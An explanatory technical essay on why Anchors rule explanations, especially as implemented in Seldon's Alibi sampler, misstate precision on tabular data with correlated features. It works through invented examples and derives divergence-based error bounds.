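# Why Anchors and similar rule explanations go wrong on tabular data with correlated features

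## What an Anchors rule claims and how it is found

Anchors is a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. It returns a short if-then rule with a few conditions that the case meets. These conditions should be enough for the model to make its prediction, whatever else is true of the case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed the idea in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) and published the full method two years later.

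Anchors works on text, images and tables. In a table, each row is one case, such as a person or a loan, and each column, or feature, records one fact about it. The model is a classifier f, a function that takes a row and returns a label. Anchors treats f as a black box, meaning it uses only the labels f returns and not the model's internals, so the same procedure works for a neural network, a random forest or a logistic regression.

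A common test case is Adult, a table of census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, trained 400 boosted decision trees on a balanced version of this table and generated rules for some of the predictions. One rule was that if a person has no capital gain or loss and has never married, the model predicts an income of at most $50,000.

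The explained case, written x, is the person whose prediction the rule is meant to explain. The rule, written A, is a set of conditions that x meets. Here the rule features are capital gain, capital loss and marital status, and the remaining features are all the other columns, including age, education and occupation. The claim is that the model would almost always return the same label if the remaining features took other values.

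Such a rule gives a sufficient condition for the model's prediction, so it doesn't cover what the model predicts for married people. It also doesn't show whether the model is right. If the model wrongly assigns a low income to every unmarried surgeon, the rule can still be good, because a reader who applies it will correctly predict the model's output.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier method, which explains a prediction by giving each feature a weight. Readers cannot tell from those weights which other cases they apply to, whereas with a rule they only have to check the conditions. In a study, 26 students predicted the model's output for new cases and could answer "I don't know". On the Adult dataset, after one explanation, students who had seen an anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, against 68.3% for LIME, but they answered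 only 43.1% of cases, against 89.2%. After a second explanation, accuracy on Adult was similar (87.4% for anchors, 89.9% for LIME). On a dataset of released prisoners, accuracy was similar after one explanation (97.8% for anchors, 98.1% for LIME), but anchors were well ahead after the second (95.8% against 72.9%).

### Precision, coverage, τ and δ

"Almost always" needs a number. Let D be a distribution over rows z, and let D(z | A) be that distribution among rows that meet the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues define the precision of a rule as

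prec(A) = E[ 1(f(x) = f(z)) ], with z drawn from D(z | A).

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the model gives z the same label as x, and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the share of matching rows that get the same label as x. A rule counts as an anchor if x meets it and its precision reaches a threshold τ, which the 2018 paper sets at 0.95. The definition works with any D. On tables, the software estimates precision on made-up rows.

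Because the software sees only a finite number of draws from D, it can be unlucky and overrate a rule. The definition therefore allows a small error level δ:

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A rule's precision under a given D is a fixed number, and the probability here refers to the random draws used to estimate it. With δ = 0.05, the procedure should wrongly accept a rule at most about one time in twenty. The guarantee covers only sampling error and takes D as given.

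Many rules may pass. Among them the method prefers the one with the widest reach, which the paper calls coverage:

cov(A) = E[ A(z) ], with z drawn from D,

where A(z) is 1 if z meets the rule and 0 if not. The full task is to find the rule with the highest coverage among all rules that satisfy the precision condition. The 2016 version looked for the shortest precise rule instead. Short rules tend to have high coverage, but one rare condition can easily apply to fewer people than two common ones.

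Seldon, a software company, maintains a widely used implementation in its Python library Alibi. Seldon's *Anchors* page gives an example from the Adult dataset, in which the model predicts a low income if a person has never married and is recorded as somebody's child in the household. The rule has precision 1.00 and coverage 0.13, meaning that the model predicted a low income for every sampled case that met the rule, and that the rule applies to 13% of the population.

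Rules with higher precision tend to have lower coverage. A rule that fixes every feature of x at its exact value has precision 1 but applies to almost no other rows. The empty rule applies to every row, and its precision is the share of all rows that receive the same label as x. If a model refuses 97% of loan applications, the empty rule passes the 0.95 threshold for every refusal but explains none of them. Seldon warns that this can happen with very imbalanced tables.

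A threshold below 1 also has a theoretical drawback. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines whether an explanation narrows down which function the model could be. For decision trees of unlimited size, an anchor with precision exactly 1 and positive coverage does narrow this down. An anchor with lower precision, however close to 1, does so only if the tree's size is limited. Roughly, this is because a large enough tree can behave arbitrarily in the few per cent of cases where the rule allows a different prediction.

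### The search

A table with 12 columns allows 4,096 combinations of features for a rule, and one with 30 columns allows more than a billion. Checking them all is out of the question when each check takes many calls to the model. The search instead builds rules from the bottom up:

1. Start from the empty rule.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that x meets. The first round yields one candidate per feature.
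3. Estimate the precision of the candidates and keep the B most precise. This is a beam search, and B is its width.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the precision of each rule kept. If the bound passes τ, the rule is an anchor.
5. Go back to step 2 with the rules kept, dropping any candidate with no more coverage than the best anchor found so far, and return that anchor when no candidates remain.

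The simplest version, with B = 1, can stop at the first rule whose lower bound passes τ. An early bad choice affects every later step, because the search never removes a condition. With a wider beam, the search keeps other candidates and can compare the coverage of several anchors. It can safely drop low-coverage candidates, since adding a condition never makes a rule apply to more rows.

Step 3 takes the most computation. Spending the same number of draws on every candidate would waste most of them on plainly poor rules. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of a row of slot machines with few pulls. Each candidate rule is a machine. One pull draws a row that meets the rule and runs the model on it, and the reward is 1 if the model's label matches that of x.

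The bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for the precision of each candidate. To pick a single candidate, it finds the one with the highest observed precision and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It draws new rows for these two, updates their intervals and repeats. It stops once the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first candidate's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. For a wider beam, the algorithm separates the best B candidates from the rest in the same way.

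The intervals are based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability accounts for data generated by another. If n draws give an observed precision p, the interval contains every value q for which n · KL(p, q) ≤ β, where β grows as δ shrinks. When all n draws agree with the prediction, the lower bound is exp(−β/n). For a test of one rule, with β = ln(1/δ) and δ = 0.05, the lower bound exceeds 0.95 after 59 draws if they all agree. If one disagrees, it takes 113 draws in total. Comparing many candidates requires a larger β. The formula in Seldon's search code gives a starting β of about 14 for 12 candidates, compared with 3 for the single test.

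If τ is still inside a rule's interval after step 3, the algorithm draws more rows for that rule until the lower bound rises above τ or the upper bound falls below it.

The current defaults in Seldon's *anchor tabular* reference are looser than the 2018 settings. The reference also calls the tolerance "tau", which is easy to confuse with the paper's τ.

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi default |
|---|---|---|
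| Precision threshold | τ = 0.95 | threshold = 0.95 |
| Error level | δ = 0.05 | delta = 0.1 |
| Tolerance between candidates | ε = 0.1 | tau = 0.15 |
| Beam width | B = 10 | beam size = 1 |

### Numeric columns

Anchors cuts each numeric column into bins and builds conditions from the bins, such as 28 < age ≤ 37, because a condition such as "age = 34" would apply to very few people. Alibi places the cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles by default, which gives four bins with about a quarter of the rows in each. In a column such as capital loss, where most people have zero, all three cuts fall at zero, leaving only two bins, "zero" and "above zero".

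In their chapter on Anchors in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, Tobias Goerke and Magdalena Lang note that rules without bins are often too specific to be informative, but that careless binning can blur the model's decision boundary. If a model's prediction changes at age 33, a condition on the bin from 28 to 37 cannot separate the two predictions, and even a rule that specifies the instance's bin for every column may fall short of τ. Alibi then returns the best rule it found, with a message that the rule missed the threshold.

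### Dependence between columns

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction* shows a search that fails in this way. For one person whom a random forest labels a high earner, the software returns seven conditions, among them "husband", "married" and "male", with precision 0.71 and coverage 0.05. Seldon attributes the failure to the small share of high earners in the table. The rule also shows that Adult's columns record overlapping information, since "husband" already implies "married" and "male".

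Statisticians call two columns dependent when the value in one carries information about the value in the other. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, give a simple example, in which a person without a job cannot have a salary above $50,000. Here is an invented table of 1,000 people that obeys this constraint:

| | Salary above $50,000 | Salary at most $50,000 | Total |
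|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Not employed | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

In the whole table, 24% of people have a high salary. This is the marginal distribution of the salary column, which ignores every other column. The share is 30% (240 of 800) among the employed and zero among those without a job. These are conditional distributions, which describe the salary column only among rows that meet a condition. If employment and salary were independent, all three shares would be 24%, and 48 people without a job would have a high salary.

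The same distinction applies to any rule. Real rows come from the data distribution, which is the joint distribution over all columns, including every dependence between them. Among the rows that meet a rule, the remaining features follow their conditional distribution given the rule, while in the whole table they follow their marginal distribution. These distributions generally differ, but they are the same when the remaining features are independent of the rule features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same distinction between two ways of filling in features that an explanation leaves out, and observe that the two agree only when the features are mutually independent.

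Here, "correlation" means any statistical dependence, including kinds that the usual correlation coefficient misses. For example, if income rises until middle age and then falls, the coefficient between age and income can be near zero even though income depends strongly on age.

Correlated features also make conflicts between rules harder to interpret. Two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same row, which Ribeiro and colleagues considered possible but unlikely. Siala and colleagues repeated the 2018 tabular experiments on three tables with four models each, and used a logic solver to look for such pairs. They found conflicts in all twelve combinations, affecting between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of rules with different predictions. But their solver only keeps the values within each column consistent and doesn't check whether values in different columns can occur together.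 It would count a conflict even if the only rows that meet both rules pair "husband" with "never married", so the percentages don't measure how often a real person would get two contradictory explanations.

### Anchors in 2025 and 2026

Sarpong and Commey describe Anchors as a widely used baseline, and *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) singles out anchors for their conceptual clarity. *MiSS* (2026) introduces a logic-based explainer for 3D point clouds and also tests it against Anchors and other rule-based methods on ten tabular datasets. *ReasonX* (2026) derives its rules from a decision tree that imitates the model. Averaged over 100 cases, its rules had higher precision and coverage than those from Anchors, but the Anchors rules were shorter. *MiSS* and *ReasonX* both use precision to compare methods, so how a study computes precision can affect the ranking of methods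 as well as the interpretation of a single rule.

Other researchers are still extending Anchors. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) stores half-finished rules from earlier explanations and adapts them to new cases. This cut the average time per explanation from 8.5 to 4.0 seconds for a random forest on Adult, and from 513 to 59 seconds for a language model that classifies film reviews. The paper also cites recent versions of Anchors for data that unfold over time, and applications in the triage of COVID-19 patients and the analysis of vegetation maps.

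## How the software builds its test rows

To estimate a rule's precision, the search needs rows that meet the rule, which by definition come from D(z | A). Ribeiro and colleagues describe in one sentence how to build these rows for tables. They take D from a validation set, which is data kept apart from training, and draw from D(z | A) by fixing the rule's conditions and "sampling the rest of the row as a whole".

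### The recipe and the definition

Split a row z into two parts, r for the rule features and s for the remaining features. Among the rows that meet the rule, the two parts follow the distribution

D(r, s | A) = D(r | A) · D(s | r).

The factor D(s | r) carries the dependence between the two parts. If r includes "husband", then s follows the distribution of sex, age and working hours among husbands. The recipe takes s from any row in the table, so its test rows follow a different distribution:

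Q(r, s | A) = D(r | A) · D(s).

The two are equal only if D(s | r) = D(s) for every r the rule allows, meaning the remaining features are independent of the rule features. In the invented employment table above, nobody without a job has a high salary. For the rule "not employed", the recipe would still give a high salary to 24% of the test rows, because that is the share in the whole table.

The published code draws the rest of the row from the whole table. The paper's sentence could also mean drawing it only from rows that already meet the rule, which would match the definition, but such rows would need no fixing.

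The designer of an explanation method is free to choose its "perturbation distribution" D, but that freedom justifies the recipe only for images. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues define D(z | A) directly as the result of keeping some patches of a picture and laying another picture over the rest, so the procedure cannot conflict with the definition. For tables, they take D from data. That choice already determines D(z | A), and the recipe produces a different distribution. They call their image distribution "quite unrealistic" and list realistic perturbations among the open problems, again with images as the example, but they raise no such concern about tables.

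### The Alibi sampler

Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* contains the sampling function of the Alibi library. Given a rule and a batch size n, which is 100 by default, the function works as follows:

1. Draw n rows at random, with replacement, from the training table. These are complete, real rows.
2. If the rule is empty, return them unchanged.
3. For each condition in the rule, look up the training rows that meet it.
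4. Intersect these lists to find the training rows that meet the whole rule.
5. If there are at least n of them, draw n with replacement and copy their rule columns, and nothing else, onto the rows from step 1.

The model then labels the resulting rows, and the share with the same label as x goes into the precision estimate.

After step 4, the function has a list of real cases to which the rule applies, as the definition of precision requires. It copies only the rule columns from these cases and drops the rest of their records. A small change to the code would make it return the whole records instead.

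The choice of donor matters for numeric conditions but not for categorical ones, since every row that meets "Relationship = Husband" has the same value in that column. If a rule requires an age above 48 and more than 45 working hours, step 5 copies both numbers from the same person, and this keeps any link between age and hours within those ranges.

### A husband on a woman's record

The 2018 paper explains one prediction from the Adult census table for a married high-school graduate, a man between 28 and 37 with a blue-collar job. The model gives him a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. Suppose the search is testing the one-condition rule "Relationship = Husband" for him. The two training rows below are invented, but the last column follows the code.

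| Column | Random row (step 1) | Matching row (step 4) | Row the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Not in family | Husband | Husband |
| Sex | Female | Male | Female |
| Marital status | Never married | Married | Never married |
| Age | 31 | 45 | 31 |
| Education | Master's | High school | Master's |
| Hours per week | 50 | 40 | 50 |

The model receives a row that describes a woman who has never married but is listed as a husband. Its label for this row counts as much as its label for a real husband would. About a third of the people in the Adult dataset are women, so about a third of the rows built for this rule list a woman as a husband.

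Suppose the search adds "Sex = Male" to the rule. Among real rows, the longer rule would have the same precision and coverage as the shorter one, because husbands are men. But when a recombined row is built from a woman's record, the added condition changes "Female" to "Male" and leaves the rest of her record in place. This changes the model's inputs, so the sampled precision can rise.

This may be why redundant conditions appear in published rules. The final rule for the blue-collar man has nine of the twelve possible conditions, including "husband", "married" and "male". Ribeiro and colleagues attribute its length to a prediction so close to the model's decision boundary that almost any change reverses it. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the rule needs all three of these conditions. The failed seven-condition rule in Seldon's income example contains the same three. Neither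 rule proves that recombination is responsible, because the search adds a condition in every round even when none helps, so a redundant one can be added by chance.

Seldon's explanation of that failure fits the way the sampler works. Only about a quarter of the people in the table are high earners, so the sampler draws too many values typical of low earners. This happens because it draws the remaining features from the whole table. If it drew them from matching rows, the relevant share of high earners would be the share among married men over 37 with a capital loss, not the share in the whole table.

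### When too few rows match

Step 5 needs at least as many matching rows as the batch size. In Seldon's income example, the training table has 30,000 rows and a full batch has 100, so the software needs another procedure to fill a full batch when a rule applies to fewer than 100 rows, or about 0.3% of the table.

The sampler then turns to partial matches, dropping the most recently added conditions first. Suppose a rule requires a rare country of origin, an age above 48 and more than 45 working hours, added in that order. Of the training rows, 300 meet the first condition, 60 meet the first two and 15 meet all three. A batch of 100 then has three parts:

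- 15 rows receive country, age and hours together, one from each of the 15 full matches.
- 60 rows receive country and age together from the 60 partial matches. The hours come from other people who work more than 45 hours.
- 25 rows receive only the country from a row that meets the first condition. Age and hours each come from a separate person who meets that one condition.

If the partial matches also run out, the sampler fills in the remaining rows by copying each rule feature from a separate donor row. These rows all still meet the rule, and each keeps its other features from the random row drawn in step 1. But the rule features can now conflict with each other, for example if a rule fixes the ranges of two numeric columns that rarely take such values together.

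The sampler has one more fallback, for a condition that no training row meets. This should be rare, because the bins come from the same table, but it can happen, for example, when more than a quarter of the rows share a column's highest value. The top cut then falls on that value, and the bin above it contains no training rows. If a new case has an even higher value and lands in this bin, the sampler draws a number uniformly between the column's minimum and maximum, so the number never reaches the bin. For a category that is missing from the training table, the sampler uses the value of x.

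If enough training rows meet the rule's other conditions, the sampler returns its batch at step 5 and skips this last fallback. The column then keeps the values of the random rows, none of which meet the condition, so the software tests the rule only on rows to which it does not apply.

### Which dependences survive

The original Anchors library in Python, on which Alibi builds, also starts from random training rows but doesn't look for rows that match the whole rule. It sets the rule features one column at a time. For a category, it writes in the value of x. For a numeric condition, it keeps the row's own value if that is already in range, and otherwise replaces it with an in-range value from a randomly chosen training row. The library can therefore lose a link between two numeric rule features that Alibi would keep. But because it leaves in-range numbers in their own rows, it preserves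 part of their link with the remaining features. The remaining features as a group still follow their distribution in the whole table, as they do in Alibi.

| Source of the test rows | Among remaining features | Among rule features | Between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution, as defined | kept | kept | kept |
| Alibi, enough full matches | kept | kept | lost |
| Alibi, partial matches | kept | kept only among columns copied together | lost |
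| Alibi, one column at a time | kept | lost | lost |
| Alibi, uniform draw for an empty bin | kept | lost for that column | lost |
| Authors' library | kept | kept only for numbers already in range | kept only for numbers already in range |

Anchors always takes the features outside the rule together from one real row, which is why the woman in the example keeps her own age, education and marital status. Only the rule features can be drawn separately, and in Alibi this happens only when too few rows match the whole rule. Anchors is commonly described as drawing every column independently, and comments in the code may have encouraged this mistake. In one comment, "remainder of the features" refers to the rule features that a partial match did not supply, which the sampler replaces with random values from the same bin.

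In Alibi, the risk to a rule depends on which columns it mentions and which it leaves out, so it differs between candidate rules. Suppose education and occupation are strongly correlated but have nothing to do with marital status. Recombination then does no harm to a rule about marital status alone, however strong that correlation is. Sampling each column separately would break the correlation. Alibi tests the empty rule only on real rows. It does the same for a rule that mentions every column, if enough rows match it fully, because all the columns then come from a single donor row. It tests the rules in between, which include nearly all the useful ones, on recombined rows.

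Other designs are possible. According to Seldon, Alibi's text explainer can use a language model to fill in the words that the rule leaves open, based on the words it keeps. In the faster mode, the model draws each missing word independently of the others, which preserves the links between the kept words and the filled-in words but loses the links among the filled-in words. The tabular explainer does the reverse. In a slower mode, each new word also depends on those already filled in. The settings listed in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* include no comparable option.

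### Coverage and precision come from different rows

Alibi measures a rule's precision on the recombined rows but its coverage on real ones. For coverage, it draws 10,000 rows from the training table with replacement at the start of a search, keeps them whole and checks each rule against them.

The output shows precision and coverage side by side, but the two figures are computed on different rows. In "Precision 1.00, coverage 0.13", coverage is the share of the population that satisfies the rule. Precision is computed on rows that attach those people's rule features to the records of people from the whole population. A reader will naturally combine the figures and conclude that the model predicts a low income for everyone in the 13%, which the precision figure doesn't establish.

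The separation is not quite complete, because the search code reuses rows to save work. Before it tests any rule, it draws 100 whole rows for the empty rule and stores them with the model's predictions. When Seldon's code proposes a rule with one condition, it starts the rule's estimate with the stored rows that meet that condition. For "husband", these are rows for real husbands. If there are 40 of them and the search adds one batch of 100 recombined rows, 40 of the 140 rows behind the estimate are real. If the search draws many more batches for the rule, the real rows become a small share of the total.

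Longer rules inherit rows in the same way. The candidate "husband and male" starts with the rows built for "husband" in which the sex column already contained "male". The remaining values in those rows come from men's records, whereas in a new row built for the two-condition rule they may come from the record of a woman whose sex the sampler has overwritten. The reported precision averages over both kinds of row, with weights that depend on how many rows the bandit algorithm drew for each rule, so it is close to, but not exactly, a precision under Q.

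### Why the design is attractive

Recombination makes it possible to test rules that match few real rows. In a table of 30,000 rows, a rule with a coverage of 0.1% matches only 30. The 0.95 threshold requires 59 agreeing draws at δ = 0.05, so 30 rows are too few even if the model gives them all the same label as x. Drawing the same rows again would add no information. Recombination can take the values in the rule's columns from any of the 30 matches and the remaining values from any row in the table, which gives up to 900,000 different test rows.

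The search depends on a supply of rows that does not run out. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that their method starts from a distribution it can sample and a model it can call, whereas many older rule-learning methods start from a fixed dataset. If the sampler ran out of rows, the search would have to stop early for the narrow rules that difficult predictions require.

The method is also simple and takes little computation. It needs a few table lookups and no statistical model of how the columns depend on each other. Such a model is hard to estimate for a table with many columns of mixed types. The remaining features come from one real row, so at least that part of each test row is realistic. But the 900,000 combinations contain no more information about real people than the 30,000 rows did. More draws narrow the confidence interval around the sampled precision, but even a very narrow interval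 can exclude the real-data precision.

### Neighbourhoods in LORE

LORE, a local rule-based explanation method that Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, also derives its rules from made-up rows, but it builds the rows before it has any rule. A genetic algorithm starts with copies of x and changes them over several generations. Crossover swaps column values between two rows, and mutation replaces values with random draws from the same column's distribution. The algorithm favours rows close to x and builds one group with the same label as x and another with a different label. LORE then trains a decision tree on both groups and takes its rule from the path x follows through the tree.

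LORE's mutation step samples each column separately from its marginal distribution. LORE therefore shares the underlying problem, and its rows are worse in one respect: mutation can break the dependence between any two columns, including dependences among the remaining features that Anchors keeps. The preference for rows close to x limits how many columns change, but a close row can still be impossible, since changing one value is enough to make the husband a woman. The formula for Q does not apply to LORE, because LORE has no rule to hold fixed while it builds its rows, and because selecting rows for closeness and label also moves them away from the data distribution in ways unrelated to correlation.

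## What the sampling estimates and how large the error can be

A rule's real-data precision is the share of real matching rows to which the model gives the same label as x. Its sampled precision is the same share among matching recombined rows. Anchors reports the sampled precision, but how often the rule correctly predicts the model's label on new cases depends on the real-data precision.

S is the set of rule features and T is the set of remaining features, so X_S and X_T are the parts r and s of a row in the earlier formulas. If P is the data distribution, real matching rows follow P(X_S | rule) · P(X_T | X_S), and recombined rows follow Q = P(X_S | rule) · P(X_T).

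The comparison is simplest for a rule that fixes each of its features at a single value, as conditions on categories do. The sampler starts from a random row of the table. With probability c, the rule's coverage, this row already meets the rule. Overwriting its rule features then changes nothing, and the model receives a real matching row. With probability 1 − c, the row doesn't meet the rule, and overwriting turns it into a new combination. Therefore

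sampled precision = c · (real-data precision) + (1 − c) · g,

where g is the share of non-matching rows that receive the label of x after the overwriting. In Seldon's rule for unmarried people recorded as somebody's child, c is 0.13. So 87% of the weight in its sampled precision falls on people to whom the rule does not apply.

### An overstated rule

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients. Twenty have a diagnosis, 16 of these receive treatment, and nobody else does.

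| | Treated | Untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not diagnosed | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Total | 16 | 984 | 1,000 |

A model flags the four patients who have the diagnosis but no treatment. Suppose Anchors explains one of these four and tests the rule "diagnosed". The model flags 4 of the 20 real patients who meet the rule, so the rule's precision on real data is 0.20. The sampler instead sets random rows to "diagnosed" and leaves their treatment values unchanged. Since 984 of the 1,000 patients are untreated, the model flags 98.4% of these rows, for an estimated precision of 0.984. The formula above gives the same figure: 0.02 · 0.20 + 0.98 · 1 = 0.984.

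The other one-condition rule, "untreated", has a sampled precision of only 0.02, so the search selects "diagnosed" and accepts it at τ = 0.95. A wider beam would not help, because Anchors returns the accepted rule with the highest coverage. The correct rule, "diagnosed and untreated", has precision 1 but covers only 0.4% of patients, against 2% for "diagnosed". The returned rule is wrong for 16 of the hospital's 20 diagnosed patients.

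All of the recombined rows describe patients who could exist, so a filter for impossible rows would remove none of them. Each patient is diagnosed and either treated or untreated, and the table contains real patients of both kinds. Only the proportions are wrong, with 1.6% treated instead of 80%.

The sampled precision also barely changes with the number of diagnosed patients the hospital treats. If it treated k of the 20, the real-data precision would be 1 − k/20 and the sampled precision 1 − k/1,000. As k rises from 0 to 19, the real-data precision falls from 1 to 0.05, while the sampled precision stays above 0.98.

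### An overlong rule

The error can also go in the other direction. Suppose a model predicts "yes" only when two yes-or-no columns, A and B, are both true. Each column is true in half of the cases, and B is true in 97% of the cases where A is true.

| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 485 | 15 | 500 |
| A false | 15 | 485 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

For a case with both properties, the rule "A" has a real-data precision of 485/500 = 0.97, enough to pass the threshold. In the recombined rows, the value of B comes from the whole table and is true half the time, so the sampled precision is 0.50. The same holds for the rule "B". The search rejects both and goes on to "A and B", which has a sampled precision of 1.

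This longer rule is correct, and its coverage is only slightly lower, at 0.485 instead of 0.50. But it contains a condition that 97% of the cases with A meet anyway. The problem grows when several columns record the same fact. Suppose the model requires A and four identical copies of B. The sampler takes all the copies outside the rule from one random row, so they are either all true or all false. The sampled precision is 0.50 for "A", stays at 0.50 as the search adds the first three copies, and rises to 1 only with the fourth. Until then, adding a copy of B looks no better than adding an irrelevant column, and the search may well pick irrelevant ones by chance.

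Whether the extra condition is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), which scores the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, calls using a marginal distribution in place of a conditional one "a very crude approximation". It explains that with the conditional distribution, a feature counts only if it matters for the prediction and is hard to predict from the features around it. B matters for the prediction but is easy to predict from A, so conditional sampling would leave it out. Someone who wants to know which inputs the model requires could therefore prefer the longer rule. But precision is meant to measure how often the prediction holds among cases that meet the rule, and for "A" it is 0.97.

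### The divergence between the two distributions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the search uses for its confidence intervals, can also compare whole distributions. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over rows drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as Q assigns less probability to rows that are common under P. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

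For a row that meets the rule, the factor P(X_S | rule) appears in both distributions and cancels, which leaves

log [ P(X_T | X_S) / P(X_T) ].

Multiplying and dividing by P(X_T | rule) splits this into

log [ P(X_T | X_S) / P(X_T | rule) ] + log [ P(X_T | rule) / P(X_T) ].

Averaging over the real rows that meet the rule gives

KL(P ‖ Q) = I(X_S ; X_T | rule) + KL( P(X_T | rule) ‖ P(X_T) ).

The term I(X_S ; X_T | rule) is the mutual information between the rule features and the remaining features, which measures how much the exact values of the rule features reveal about the rest of the row, given that the rule holds. The term is zero if the rule fixes the exact value of every rule feature. It can be positive if a numeric condition allows a range of values. For example, among people between 28 and 37, the older ones tend to have worked for more years, and recombining rows removes this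 link.

The other term measures how much the rule shifts the remaining features away from their distribution in the whole table. In the hospital example, 80% of diagnosed patients receive treatment, against 1.6% of all patients. This shift accounts for the entire divergence of 2.81 nats.

*Deciding What to Model* (2022), a paper on reinforcement learning, states that the mutual information of two variables equals the average divergence of one variable's conditional distribution, given the other, from its marginal distribution. So if a rule fixes the features in S at the values of a person chosen at random from the table, the expected divergence is exactly I(X_S ; X_T).

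That average can be small even when the error for a rare rule is large. In the hospital, the divergence is 2.81 nats for "diagnosed" but only 0.016 for "not diagnosed", and 98% of patients are not diagnosed. The mutual information between diagnosis and treatment is therefore just 0.07 nats. This matters because the rules that apply to a small group are often the ones that explain unusual predictions.

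When too few rows match, Alibi can draw the rule features one by one, each from a row that meets only its own condition. The divergence then gains a further term:

KL( P(X_S | rule) ‖ ∏ P(X_i | condition i) ), with the product over the features i in S.

This term again has two parts. One is the dependence among the rule features within the matching rows, measured as the divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their separate distributions. *Deep Generative Sampling in the Dual Divergence Space* (2024) calls this quantity the multivariate mutual information and applies it to the pixels of an image. The other is a shift in each feature's distribution, because people who meet all the conditions differ from people who meet one. For a rule with "age above 48" and "more than 45 working hours", the sampler would take ages from everyone above 48, including retired people, few of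 whom work such hours.

No term in the divergence can be negative, so drawing the rule features separately never brings the test rows closer to the real ones by this measure. The extra term from drawing them separately is zero if every condition fixes a single value.

### A bound on the precision error

A divergence in nats doesn't directly show how wrong a precision can be. The total variation distance does. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. "The model returns the label of x" is one such event. Its probability is the real-data precision under P and the sampled precision under Q, so

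| sampled precision − real-data precision | ≤ TV(P, Q).

The bound holds for every model, and some model always reaches it. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds the total variation distance using the KL divergence, but it is uninformative above 2 nats, where the right-hand side exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), and its bound stays below 1 for any finite divergence.

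| | "Diagnosed" | "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Real-data precision | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Sampled precision | 0.984 | 0.50 |
| Size of the error | 0.784 | 0.47 |
| Total variation distance | 0.784 | 0.47 |
| Divergence in nats | 2.81 | 0.56 |
| Tighter of the two bounds from the divergence | 0.97 | 0.53 |

In both examples, the error equals its upper bound, the total variation distance, because only one column remains and the model's answer depends entirely on it. In a real table, the bound is usually loose. For the rule "husband" in the Adult table, the women among the recombined rows are enough to make the distance about one third or more, but this mismatch causes no error for a model that ignores sex. Adding columns can increase the distance but never reduce it, and in a wide table it may be close to 1 for most rules, whatever their actual errors.

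For a rule that fixes single values, rearranging the first formula gives the exact error:

sampled precision − real-data precision = (1 − c) · (g − real-data precision).

The error is zero whenever the model behaves the same on average for overwritten rows and real matching rows, however strong the correlations are. For the error to be large, the rule must shift some of the remaining features, and the model's output must depend on those same features after the rule has fixed the others. A table of correlation coefficients therefore cannot show which rules are affected.

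The formula also limits how badly a rule can be overstated. Real matching rows make up a share c of the test rows, so their failures must show up in the sampled precision with at least that weight:

1 − real-data precision ≤ (1 − sampled precision) / c.

For a rule with a sampled precision of exactly 0.95, this leaves the following range:

| Coverage | Lowest real-data precision |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
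| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 or less | near 0 |

Broad rules are therefore fairly safe, but for narrow ones the sampled figure guarantees almost nothing. The hospital rule is as bad as the inequality permits, since 0.016 / 0.02 = 0.80. The inequality is not guaranteed for rules with numeric ranges, because the sampler may replace the exact age or income in a random row that already meets the rule with another value from the range. The test rows then no longer contain a share c of unchanged real rows.

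### What more samples change

The gap between the precision observed after n draws and the real-data precision is the sum of two differences:

(observed − sampled precision) + (sampled precision − real-data precision).

More draws shrink the sampling error, the difference between observed and sampled precision, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but they don't change the difference between sampled and real-data precision. If the observed precision of "diagnosed" is 0.984, then with δ = 0.05 and the single-rule test described earlier, the confidence interval runs from 0.972 to 0.992 after 1,000 draws, from 0.981 to 0.987 after 10,000, and from 0.9837 to 0.9843 after a million, and all three intervals are far above the real-data precision of 0.20.

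The statistical guarantee in Ribeiro and colleagues still holds, but for precision under Q, because the samples are drawn from Q. If a rule's precision is above τ under Q but below τ on real data, drawing more samples makes the search more likely to accept the rule. With an observed precision of 0.984, the search accepts "diagnosed" after about 183 draws. A stricter δ of 0.001 only delays this to about 422 draws.

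Raising τ can help, but it requires many more draws. For a rule that fixes single values, the inequality above ensures a real-data precision of 0.95 if the sampled precision is at least 1 − 0.05 · c. With a coverage of 2%, that threshold is 0.999, and confirming it takes about 3,000 draws without one disagreement. If the table has enough rows, it is simpler to draw whole rows at random and keep those that meet the rule. About 2,950 rows yield on average the 59 matching cases that the ordinary test requires, and the model has to label only those 59. Recombination therefore saves nothing in the worst case. Its advantage in supplying many test rows for a narrow rule depends on the overwritten rows resembling real ones.

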